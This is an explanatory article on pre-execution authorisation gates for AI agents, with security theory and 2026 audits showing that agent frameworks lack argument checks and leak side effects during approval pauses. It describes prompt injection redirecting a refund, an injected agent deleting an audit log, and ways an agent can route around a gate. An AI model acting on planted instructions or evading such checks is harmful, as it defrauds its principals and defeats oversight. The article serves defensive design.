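# Pre-execution verification gates for AI agents: what they can and cannot guarantee

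## What a pre-execution gate does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A pre-execution gate checks a chosen action before it runs, and the action runs only if the gate returns "allow". Engineers put gates in front of actions that have side effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own computation, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent email. Long before language models, computer security experts called for a check on every access to a protected resource, a condition known as complete mediation. Agents add a model that chooses actions after reading text written by strangers and may answer the same request differently on different days.

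The number of things agents can do has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A growing share of those tools act on the world instead of only reading from it.

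### An 80-dollar refund

Suppose a shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, and the model generates a request to refund 80 dollars to a named account. This request is a tool call, which is structured text that names a function, such as `issue_refund`, and gives the order number, account and amount as arguments. No money has moved yet. The agent's runtime, the ordinary program around the model, parses the call and runs the function, which sends a request to a payment provider under the shop's credentials. The provider accepts the request and pays the refund.

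The last chance to stop the refund comes just before the provider accepts it. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls this point the finality boundary and sets different rules before and after it. A failure before the boundary counts as a denial and has no effect. Once the provider may have accepted, a missing reply leaves the outcome unknown, and the caller has to look up the original request by its identifier. If the caller instead assumes the refund failed and sends another, it could cost the shop 160 dollars.

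### The steps, in order

Published designs differ in which steps they include. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the plainest outline, and other work adds detail.

The gate starts by converting the call to a standard form. A model can write the same refund with its arguments in another order, or with a stray space in the account name, and a rule that compares raw text will miss some variants. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company behind the system of the same name, gives an example in which three spellings of one email call reduce to identical bytes, and so to a single digest. (A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data; in practice, any change to the data gives a different one.) The policy cannot check details that the standard form discards, so the form should discard only details that the tool also ignores.

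Next the gate establishes the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the refund would go out. Surapani and colleagues count several parties to a single call: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the service that receives the call. Here the customer wants the refund but the shop pays for it, so the customer's request is not sufficient authority. The agent's credential isn't sufficient either, because the agent uses the same one for every refund it proposes. In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) base the level of authority on who started the task: 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override. The model never sets this level. A deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate refuses a request to delete a file under an operator's ordinary authority, which is only 1.

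Then the gate reads the policy (the written rules) and the current facts, both from places the model cannot write to. If the model could add an account to the approved list, whatever corrupted the refund could also corrupt the list. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, allows no part of the policy to come from model output at any stage, even when someone drafts the rules in advance. But Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, let a language model translate plain-English policies into formal rules, which is convenient and probably tolerable if a person reads the result before installing it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies gates that look up facts for an airline's booking agent, such as whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, before the cancellation runs. The refund gate would look up whether the customer paid for the order, from which account,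 and how much the shop has already returned.

Now the gate can decide on the concrete values. In ScopeGate, the gate that Mellafe Zuvic built, the tool must appear in the policy and each restricted argument, such as the account, must belong to an approved set. The amount *a* must satisfy

finite(*a*) and 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling.

Where the policy requires one, the call also needs a trusted idempotency key, an identifier that lets the system recognise a repeat of the same request. ScopeGate denies everything else. In an early prototype, the amount rule rejected only amounts above the ceiling, so it let through NaN, the "not a number" value of computer arithmetic. The comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" evaluates to false. The repaired rule rejects any amount that isn't shown to be acceptable.

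If the policy requires a person's approval for a call, the approval must apply only to that exact call. In the UT Austin slides, an approval record holds a digest of the request, the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes after issue, in the example) and a random value that works only once. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also computes the digest over the complete call, so changing 80 to 800 in the call voids the approval. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, a failed attempt still uses up the approval, and an approved call must still pass the other checks. If the policy permits one message per task, a second message fails even if it is approved.

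Minutes can pass between approval and payment, and the facts may change in the meantime. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a payment on invoice 4711 is approved, but the vendor is then added to a block list. The approval lapses because the state it relied on has changed. To catch such changes, *CONTINUITY* (2026) adds a second check, against the current state, at the point where the action takes effect. Attackers can also exploit this delay. In the attack that *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes, a web page shows a harmless recipient while the user reads and clicks "approve", then swaps in another as the browser submits the form. The defence compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones and aborts if either differs.

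The action that runs must also be the one the gate checked. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lists this among the assumptions behind its guarantees. For a refund, this is simple to ensure by forwarding the checked arguments and discarding the model's original text. It is harder for a deployment script, because the approved command can pull in other files that someone has edited since the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reviews work on this problem, including a design that ties a one-time approval to the exact bytes that will run. It also reports the term "approval laundering" for approvals that record the initial command but omit what it triggers.

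A gate can also keep a record of each action. The AAM/5C design writes its log entry before it sends the action and refuses the action if the write fails, so no payment can be sent without a log entry. That entry shows only what was about to happen, so the UT Austin slides also call for a receipt afterwards, with the identifiers that the outside service assigned and the effects that someone observed. The slides state that the agent's own report is not evidence. Records also help prevent duplicates. In the vendor's own test on a single workstation, Fatmi replayed one request a million times across 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. The tested gate recognises duplicates by the digest of the call, so it would treat two genuine 80-dollar refunds to one account as a repeat unless the call included something like an order number.

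### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers split a gate into two parts. The policy decision point evaluates the call against the policy and the current state, then returns a decision. The policy enforcement point holds the call until that decision arrives. In the algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the enforcement point intercepts the call, the decision point evaluates it, the system logs the decision, and the call runs only after any required approval. The terms come from network security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes them from SP 800-207, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, and applies the enforcement point to the agent's actions instead of the user's access to a resource. The agent may then be allowed to read the customer's order but not to move the funds.

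A gate is effective only if the tool call cannot run without its approval. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) enforces its decisions through a hook in the agent's runtime, which is code that runs before each tool call and makes the call wait. Fatmi places enforcement later, in the program that performs the action, which rejects any request without a signed permit matching the call's digest, the policy version and a digest of the current state. Surapani and colleagues describe the trade-off between such placements and recommend using several layers. A gate close to the model can take account of what the user asked and which documents the agent has read, but calls can bypass it. A gate close to the payment provider is much harder to bypass, but it may have only a valid credential and an amount to check.

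### Allow, ask, deny

Most gates return one of three answers, though the names vary. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) uses allow, prompt and deny, while Yuan and colleagues use allow, pending and block. The shop's policy might allow refunds of up to 100 dollars to the account that paid, refer larger ones to a member of staff, and deny any refund to an account unconnected with the order. The middle answer is for actions that break no rule but have serious enough consequences to deserve a second look.

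Sometimes a gate can't get an answer because the policy server is down, a rule crashes on unexpected input, or the reviewer has gone home. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, while a fail-open gate lets it through. Guerin and Guerin count an unreachable authorisation service as a denial, and the UT Austin slides tell students never to treat an operator's absence as permission. Failing closed reduces availability, since no customer can get a refund while the policy server is down.

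A gate can fail closed without denying by default. ScopeGate denies every tool that the policy does not list. Jin and colleagues' procedure fails closed on malformed calls and unknown tools, but it lets a registered tool run if no rule matches it and nobody has marked it as needing confirmation. If a developer adds a refund tool and forgets to write a rule for it, ScopeGate blocks the tool, while Jin and colleagues' procedure may well let it run.

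### Rules, models and people as verifiers

The verifier is whatever makes the gate's decision. If it is a fixed rule, the same inputs always give the same answer, so an auditor can reproduce a decision months later. But a rule covers only what its writer foresaw. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 harmless tool calls through their gate, and it stopped six, all legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack pattern. They also concede that their rules may miss new kinds of attack.

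The verifier can instead be a second language model, which can judge questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the customer's complaint supports a refund. But its answers may vary between runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this makes audit logs impossible to verify, because nobody can reproduce the logged decision.

A human reviewer may know things that are in no database, and can speak for the principal in a way software cannot. But people tire, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for confirmation lead to mechanical approval. They also warn that a bare "Allow this action?" hides what the reviewer would be authorising. Many systems combine verifiers. For example, *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) applies explicit rules first, then assesses the meaning of cases the rules leave open, and sends any still unresolved to a final adjudication stage.

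### Prompt injection, and controls that resemble a gate

Much of the interest in gates comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read to change what the agent does. The kettle complaint could include the line "refunds for this order now go to the following account". A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no dependable way of telling them apart, so it may propose the refund with the attacker's account filled in. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy because it uses its authority for the wrong party. The gate blocks the refund because the account is not on the approved list, so it doesn't need to recognise the planted sentence as malicious. But if the text leads the agent to refund a customer who is owed nothing, the account and amount will both pass the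 gate's checks, and only a rule about eligibility could block the refund.

Several other controls do related work, and product descriptions often confuse them. Tool exposure determines in advance which tools an agent may call at all. Per-call authorisation determines whether this principal may make this call, with these values, now. Mellafe Zuvic's paper focuses on the difference because widely used agent frameworks provide tool exposure by default but leave per-call authorisation to the developer. Checking argument types can't replace per-call authorisation, since the attacker's account number is as well-formed as the customer's. *Ajar* (2026) gives a similar banking example, in which the task is to update standing order 7 but the faulty call updates number 6. Both the correct and faulty calls use the right tool, so a control that checks only tool names cannot distinguish them.

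Text filters are meant to catch malicious input before the model acts on it. They lower the rate of bad proposals, but an attacker can keep retrying, and even a small failure rate matters when the action is irreversible. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. It can stop a command from wiping a disk, but at the operating-system level a refund to the wrong account is just another permitted network request. Logging helps people assign blame and repair damage afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the action. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that was asked to summarise customer feedback and, after an injection, issued a database command to delete the audit log.

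Evidence about gates therefore has to cover three questions. The first is whether the gate makes the right decision, blocking the refund to the attacker and allowing the one for the broken kettle. The second is whether the action that runs is the one the gate approved, with the same 80 dollars and the same account reaching the payment provider, and whether the facts behind the approval still hold at that point. The third is whether every route to the money passes through the gate. An agent that cannot get a refund through `issue_refund` may still have a browser logged in to the payment provider's website, or a shell from which it can call the provider directly. Yuan and colleagues state that their gate offers no defence against calls made outside the software it instruments.

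## What a gate can enforce in theory

The requirement that every route to a resource pass through a check goes back at least to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force asked a panel of specialists how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer. It concentrated on the legitimate user who writes a hostile program, because locked rooms and passwords don't stop someone who already has access. An agent that has read a planted instruction is in much the same position, because it holds valid credentials that the shop wants it to use.

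### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

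If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. For example, if a maintenance script can pay refunds without going through an agent's gate, any guarantee about refunds also depends on that script and on everyone who can edit it.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson held that even when testers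 find no way into a system, its security remains unknown.

By this standard, a language model makes a poor reference monitor even if its measured error rate is very low, because nobody can test it on every input or work out from its internals how it will answer. A short set of fixed rules is more likely to meet the standard, and a few recent agent gates come with machine-checked proofs.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, generalized the requirement to invoke the gate every time into the principle of complete mediation. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For example, if a payment service crashes and resends its queued refunds on restart, the gate must check those refunds too. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

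Saltzer and Schroeder paired complete mediation with fail-safe defaults, the rule that a system should refuse access unless something grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody complains about, while a mistake in a rule that lists what is forbidden tends to let something through, possibly without anyone noticing. ScopeGate's early amount rule, which let "not a number" pass, was a mistake of the second kind. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) had become a staple of security work, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

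### The confused deputy

A check can run every time and still give the wrong party what it wants. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrated this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers had given it a licence to write files in that directory.

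Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the request, found the licence and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority over the user's files from the user and authority over SYSX from Tymshare, but no way to state which it was using for a particular write. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone other than its author granted the licence. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

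Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user hands the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who has no token for the billing file can't direct the compiler's output there.

A refund agent mixes authority in the same way when it uses the shop's right to pay to send money to an account number supplied by the customer. A payment provider that checks only the shop's credential repeats Tymshare's mistake. In a capability design, the order system would give the agent a token good for one refund, on one order, to the account that paid. The agent would have no field for entering a different account, but it could still refund an order that doesn't qualify.

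### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies even a perfectly built monitor could enforce. His monitor follows a program one step at a time. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can only stop the program just before a step that would break the policy.

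Write σ for a run, meaning a sequence of steps that may be finite or endless, and *p*(σ) for "the monitor accepts σ". Three constraints follow:

- The policy has to judge each run by itself. A system complies if *p*(σ) is true of every run σ that it can produce.
- If *p* rejects a partial run, it rejects every continuation of that run. The program might halt right there, so the monitor can't tolerate a violation in the hope that later steps will repair it.
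- If *p* rejects σ, it already rejects some finite beginning of σ, because the monitor has to act at a definite step.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, the technical term for a rule that something never happens. Schneider's simplest example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "nothing read" and "has read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the agent reads a file. In "has read", it permits every step except sending.

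A gate cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still do nothing, and there is never a moment when it has definitely broken a promise to serve the customer eventually. Similarly, a gate can block a refund to the wrong account, but it can't ensure that the owner of the broken kettle ever gets her 80 dollars. Adding a deadline, such as "within 24 hours", makes the rule a safety property because there is now a definite moment of violation, but a monitor still can't enforce it because it would have to stop time to prevent the violation.

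Gates fail to enforce rules about information flow for a different reason. Suppose the shop's agent must not reveal to suppliers that the shop is short of cash. The agent reads the bank balance, then writes to a supplier, "We would like to pay in 30 days." This email leaks information only if the agent would have written something different with plenty of cash in the bank, such as an offer to pay at once. The actual run is the same either way, so no check on that run can determine whether the email leaks anything. In Schneider's terms, information flow is a policy about the whole set of possible runs and cannot be reduced to a test on each one.

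A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email to suppliers after reading the balance". This keeps the balance out of later emails but also blocks harmless ones. Schneider points out that every monitor said to prevent information flow actually enforces a stricter rule of this kind. Stricter rules are always available, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. For the same reason, several gates in a row enforce all their rules together. At the extreme, a gate could enforce every safety rule by blocking everything, but the agent could then do nothing useful.

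### Ten refunds of 900 dollars

Suppose a shop's policy limits each refund to 1,000 dollars. An agent that has followed a planted instruction proposes ten refunds of 900 dollars each. The gate checks each refund against the limit and approves all ten, so the shop pays out 9,000 dollars. The gate applied the rule correctly, because the rule limits the size of each refund and not the total.

To limit the total, the gate needs memory. Let *T* be the sum of the refunds it has allowed today and *L* a daily limit. For a new amount *a*, the gate tests

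*a* ≤ 1,000 and *T* + *a* ≤ *L*

and, if it allows the refund, replaces *T* with *T* + *a*. With *L* at 2,000 dollars, two refunds pass and bring *T* to 1,800. The next would bring it to 2,700, so the gate blocks it and the seven after it.

A daily refund limit is still a safety property, because once the day's refunds exceed the limit, no later refund can lower the total. Basin (2012) places history-based access control in the same class. Schneider concedes that some rules would need ever-growing memory, but he expects real policies to need little, and a running total takes a few bytes.

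Deciding whose refunds to add up is harder. If the gate keeps a total per customer, an attacker can get around the limit by spreading the refunds over ten accounts. A total for the whole shop prevents this, but the attacker can then use up the limit by ten in the morning, leaving honest customers unable to get refunds until midnight. If the shop runs several copies of the gate, they must also share the same total. With five copies that each keep their own, all ten refunds can go through, two per copy.

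### Monitors that hold or change actions

Schneider's monitor can only stop a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one, and edit automata, which can do both. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that outputs nothing would count as a success.

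Suppose a rule requires every refund to have a matching entry in the accounts. A run breaks this rule just after a refund and complies one step later, once the entry exists. A monitor that can only stop the program may be wrong whichever way it handles the refund. If it lets the refund through, the agent may halt before making the entry, and if it stops the agent, it may cut off a run that was about to comply. An edit automaton holds the refund back until the agent tries to make the entry and then releases both, so the refund is never issued if the entry never comes.

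Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, worked out which rules this technique can enforce. It covers rules under which an endless run complies if and only if it keeps returning to a compliant state. These include every safety property a monitor could enforce by stopping the program, and many rules about transactions that are invalid halfway through but valid at the end.

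This helps less with agents than it might seem, because the monitor has to report success to the agent while it holds the refund, so that the agent carries on. Ligatti and colleagues admit that this is impossible for some actions, such as sending email. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's reply, see what the program does with it and then decide whether to send the email. Their 2003 work shows more generally that if a monitor has to pass on each valid action before it receives the next one, and the program may attempt actions in any order, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit the actions. Ligatti and colleagues expect this case in interactive programs, which need an answer from one action before they continue. Most agents work that way, since the model reads the result of one tool call before it chooses another.

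Holding actions back suits work that can wait, such as a database transaction or a batch of payments due in the evening. Often a designer can avoid the problem by reversing the order of the steps in the rule. "No refund without an earlier entry in the accounts" is a plain safety property, and the AAM/5C design enforces a rule of this kind because it does not act until it has written its log entry.

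### The guarantee, with its conditions

For rules that a monitor can enforce, the guarantee takes the form of a conditional. If

- every route to the protected effect passes through the gate,
- the call that runs is the call the gate checked,
- the facts the gate read still hold when the call takes effect, and
- the gate is intact, meaning that nobody has altered its code, rules or records and that it applies the rules as written,

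then no effect that the written policy forbids will occur.

Suppose a forbidden refund goes out. Every refund passes through the gate, so the gate allowed a call, and the call that ran was the one it allowed. An intact gate allows a call only if the policy permits it on the facts the gate has read, and those facts still held when the money moved. The policy therefore permitted the refund, which contradicts the assumption that it was forbidden.

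A shop whose rule is "refund only the account that paid, and only once per order" can lose money if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, if the agent also has a browser logged in to the payment provider's website, it can send a refund to the attacker's account from there, and the refund won't appear in the gate's log. Schneider warns more generally that a rule against sending messages is only as good as the designer's list of ways to send one, and some of those ways may be hard to find deep in the system. Proving that such a list is complete is a separate problem.

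Even with the browser route closed, the provider can pay a refund the gate didn't check if the runtime forwards the model's original text instead of the checked arguments. Suppose the text contains the account field twice. The gate's software reads the first value, which is the customer's account, but the provider's software reads the last, which is the attacker's, and sends the refund there.

If a gate keeps its record of refunded orders in a file that the agent can write to, the agent can delete a line and make that order eligible for a refund again. Schneider requires that the monitored program have no write access to the monitor's variables or rules, which in practice means running the gate somewhere the agent can't access.

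### Between the check and the use

The condition about facts is the hardest to meet, because every gate reads the facts before the action takes effect, and they can change in between. Programmers call the resulting errors time-of-check to time-of-use errors. For example, the running total *T* is 900 dollars and the limit is 2,000 when two more refunds of 900 arrive together. Two workers inside the gate each read *T*, compute a new total of 1,800 and allow the refund. The shop has now paid out 2,700 dollars, although both checks were correct on the facts they used.

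Saltzer and Schroeder described this hazard in systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. They wanted designers to be sceptical of this shortcut and to update every remembered result whenever the authority changes. They also noted that withdrawing authority while someone is using it is awkward, because letting the person finish may expose the data and cutting the person off may ruin the work. The same choice arises when approval is withdrawn from an agent halfway through a long task.

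A second check just before the payment shortens the interval, but removing it requires making the check and the change one indivisible step. For the total, a single database operation can do this. It tests *T* + *a* ≤ *L* and, if that holds, raises *T* by *a*, which reserves the money. The second worker then finds 1,800 already committed and blocks its payment. If a reserved payment definitely fails, the gate lowers *T* again. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays until someone looks it up.

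That works because the gate controls *T*. It doesn't control the provider's list of frozen accounts, which can change while a payment goes through. Some services accept a condition with the request and test it themselves at the moment of payment. If a service doesn't, the shop can promise a weaker rule, such as "The account was on the approved list no more than five seconds before the gate sent the payment." A gate can enforce that rule without controlling the list.

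### Shell commands

The guarantee also depends on the gate being able to predict what a call will do. This is easy for `issue_refund`, because the order, account and amount determine the effect. But many agents also have a shell, which runs a line of text as a program.

No gate can correctly decide, for every possible command, whether running it would delete the audit log. If a program *Q* only calculates and never touches the log, the command "run *Q*, then delete the log" deletes the log if and only if *Q* finishes. A gate that always answered correctly could therefore determine whether any such *Q* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Under the theorems about edit automata, a monitor can likewise enforce a rule only if some procedure can always decide whether a finite run complies with it.

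If a gate killed every command after 60 seconds, it could in principle determine what a command would do by first running it on a copy of the machine. But the copy would need the same files, the same clock and the same replies from the network. If the command downloads a script and executes it, the effect depends on what a remote server sends, and the server can send a harmless script to the copy and a different one to the real machine.

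A gate that classifies arbitrary commands before they run will get some of them wrong, and its designer can only choose which kind of error to favour. A gate that over-blocks allows only the commands whose effects it can establish and refuses the rest, many of them harmless. One that under-blocks refuses only the commands it identifies as dangerous, so it can miss a deletion hidden in an ordinary-looking build script. Over-blocking seems the better choice when effects can't be undone, and it also follows from the principle of fail-safe defaults.

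Designers can avoid part of the dilemma by giving the agent a few narrow tools instead of a shell. Similarly, Anderson thought a secure database query system was feasible even on the flawed machines of 1972, provided that trustworthy people built it and its users could only make queries, not write programs.

Another option is to keep the shell and check each step when the program attempts it. Schneider's monitor can stop a deletion at that point, whatever command led to it. Turing's result limits prediction, which the monitor doesn't need. Operating systems can do this for files, but at that level the check has a file name and a user's identity, and no information about whether the customer asked for the deletion.

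### What no such theorem covers

The guarantee covers only the written policy, so a company can meet every condition and still lose money if the policy is wrong. Tymshare's billing file is an example. According to Hardy, the operating system checked the write, nobody had tampered with the check, and the system opened the file named in the request. The error was in the rule that let the compiler write anywhere in SYSX.

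A rule can also be wrong for mundane reasons. If whoever writes the policy sets a refund limit of 100,000 in cents but the refund tool uses dollars, the limit permits refunds a hundred times larger than intended. Schneider treats translating an informal requirement into a formal rule as an old problem of software engineering, and he recommends deriving consequences from the rule and running it on test scenarios. These checks may well catch the unit error, but they are less likely to reveal a missing rule. If the shop adds a tool that issues gift cards and someone lists it in the policy without a limit, the agent can give away in gift cards what the refund limit stops it from giving away in refunds.

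Anderson also left user identification outside the reference monitor, along with the physical protection of the machine and its communication lines. A gate that receives a stolen staff login will therefore apply the rules for staff to whoever is using it.

A gate also does not prevent harm from actions that the policy permits and that its author would still permit if asked. A customer with an intact kettle can get an 80-dollar refund by sending a convincing photograph of damage, because the refund goes to the right account, is under the ceiling and is the first on that order. An agent with permission to email customers can tell all of them, one permitted message at a time, that a safe product is dangerous. The shop could add a rule against false statements, but the gate would need a way to check whether a statement is true.

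## What audits of agent frameworks found

The guarantee assumes that there is a gate in front of the action and that the action waits for the gate's result. Most developers leave this part of an agent to an agent framework, a library that takes the tool call a model proposes, finds the matching function and runs it. In 2026, several researchers examined what the common frameworks do after a model proposes a call and before the call takes effect.

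The core of these audits can be done without a model. An auditor can read the framework's source code and trace a call from the parser to the function, or run a handwritten call through the real framework and check a log of its side effects. The results are repeatable because the framework is ordinary software, and it handles a scripted call the same way it would handle that call from a model. These tests establish what happens if a model proposes a given call, but how often models propose it has to be measured separately.

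### Who checks the argument values

Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of three open-source packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The aim was to find a fixed check that compares a tool call's argument values with a policy before the call has any side effect, and blocks the call if it can't establish that the values are allowed. By default, all three packages control which tools are exposed to the agent, but none has such a check.

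LangGraph's tool-running component looks up the proposed tool's name in a table and calls the matching function. A shared base class usually checks the shape of the input first, for example that an amount is a number. Developers can attach callbacks that run around each call, but a callback's return value can't block the call. LlamaIndex also looks up the name and passes the model's arguments to the function. If the name isn't in the table, LlamaIndex returns "not found" to the model and raises no security event, so repeated attempts to use tools the agent was never given look the same as misspelled tool names.

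Of the audited frameworks, Stripe's toolkit handles money most directly. It offers a list of permitted actions and relies on Stripe's restricted keys, which limit the kinds of operation a program may perform. Within those limits, the public code forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied. A shop could use these controls to forbid refunds altogether, but not to cap them at 100 dollars or require that they go to the account that paid.

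Mellafe Zuvic also ran the frameworks. One test connected two real LangChain tools to a mock merchant system and fed in a fixed call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the mock system recorded the new account. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result, while ScopeGate denied the call.

The claim is deliberately narrow. Mellafe Zuvic read only public source code, tested no live service and claimed no vulnerability in any of the products. Stripe also runs a remote server whose code isn't public and which may check more. The finding is also about defaults, since developers can switch on LangChain's human-approval component or write a check inside the refund function itself. The audit therefore shows that an agent built without extra work has no check, but not how many deployed agents lack one.

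Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorisation by default in any of the three. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but the result is easy for others to check. They say their findings corroborate Mellafe Zuvic's, though LangGraph is the only framework that both audits covered.

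Dantuluri and Sundi also rated the coverage provided by the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules as partial. Under those rules, an access token is valid for only one server, so a thief can't use it on another, but the rules don't narrow an agent's authority when it hands work to a second agent. They point out that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

### Four conditions for a stop

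When a developer does switch on approval, the action still has to wait for it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this along with two related controls, cancellation and timeouts. Khan first wrote down what an operator would expect of them:

- **B1, approval:** while a run waits for a decision, none of its gated effects happens.
- **B2, rejection:** a rejected effect never executes.
- **B3, resumption:** resuming a run never makes an intended effect happen twice.
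- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, the run causes no more effects.

An effect counts as having happened once the tool can no longer undo it on its own, such as when it submits an email for delivery. All four conditions are safety properties in Schneider's sense, so a monitor in the right place could enforce them. None of them requires that approved work ever gets done.

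For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could break the condition and decided in advance what would count as a violation. Log entries stood in for real side effects. Khan tested six implementations: LangGraph, its JavaScript port LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first five can ask for approval before an action. The CrewAI feature Khan examined asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left CrewAI out of the approval results.

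### An email sent during the pause

Suppose the shop's workflow handles a 400-dollar refund in one step with two parallel branches. One branch asks a member of staff for approval and then pays. The other emails the customer that the refund is on its way. In LangGraph, events would unfold like this:

1. The runtime starts both branches.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and raises a special exception, which suspends that branch.
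3. The email branch isn't waiting for anything, so it runs, and the mail provider accepts the message.
4. When the step ends, the runtime starts no further steps and returns the approval request to the program that called it.
5. The member of staff clicks "reject". The refund branch ends without paying, but the customer already has the email.

A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because nobody can answer the approval request until step 4. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran during the pause every time. In a demonstration that replaced the log entry with a real web request, the web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

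This parallel-branch leak, which Khan calls a sibling leak, appeared in all five implementations that have an approval gate. Because LangGraph.js is a port, the five represent four independent designs. Each schedules work differently: LangGraph runs branches in rounds, LlamaIndex reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages, and OpenAI's runs the tool calls that a model makes in a single turn. A programming mistake in one product therefore can't explain the pattern. Khan leaves open whether the cause is a shared design habit or the limits of the underlying programming languages.

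To find which side effects still run while LangGraph waits for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval gate and one to three side effects. All 577 effects parallel to the gate and in the same step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 effects downstream of the gate. So LangGraph's approval request stops the workflow only at the end of the current step.

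The 363 downstream effects matter for judging how serious this problem is. An action that follows the approval request on the same branch waits, as the refund did in the example. The action that runs without waiting is elsewhere in the same step, and the developer either thought it needed no approval or expected the pause to cover it.

### Resuming, cancelling and timing out

Khan's other tests had mixed results.

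| Implementation | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Earlier effect repeats on resume | Effect occurs after cancellation | Effect occurs after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, for tools on a worker thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, for tools on a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, for tools on a worker thread | yes |
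| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, for tools on a worker thread | no |
| CrewAI | no gate to test | not tested | yes, for tools on a worker thread | effect occurs before the late timeout report |

LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by restarting the interrupted piece of the workflow from the beginning. If that piece charges a card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment charges the card again. The three frameworks without this problem keep a record of completed work. A payment provider that recognises idempotency keys would also prevent the second charge, if the tool sends the same key both times.

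Whether a tool stops when an operator cancels it depends on how the tool is written. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands control back to the scheduler, and such tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. It can't interrupt a tool that is busy on a separate thread, so the operator sees "cancelled" while the thread goes on to send the payment. In JavaScript, even tools that regularly hand back control kept running. The operator is unlikely to know which kind of tool is running.

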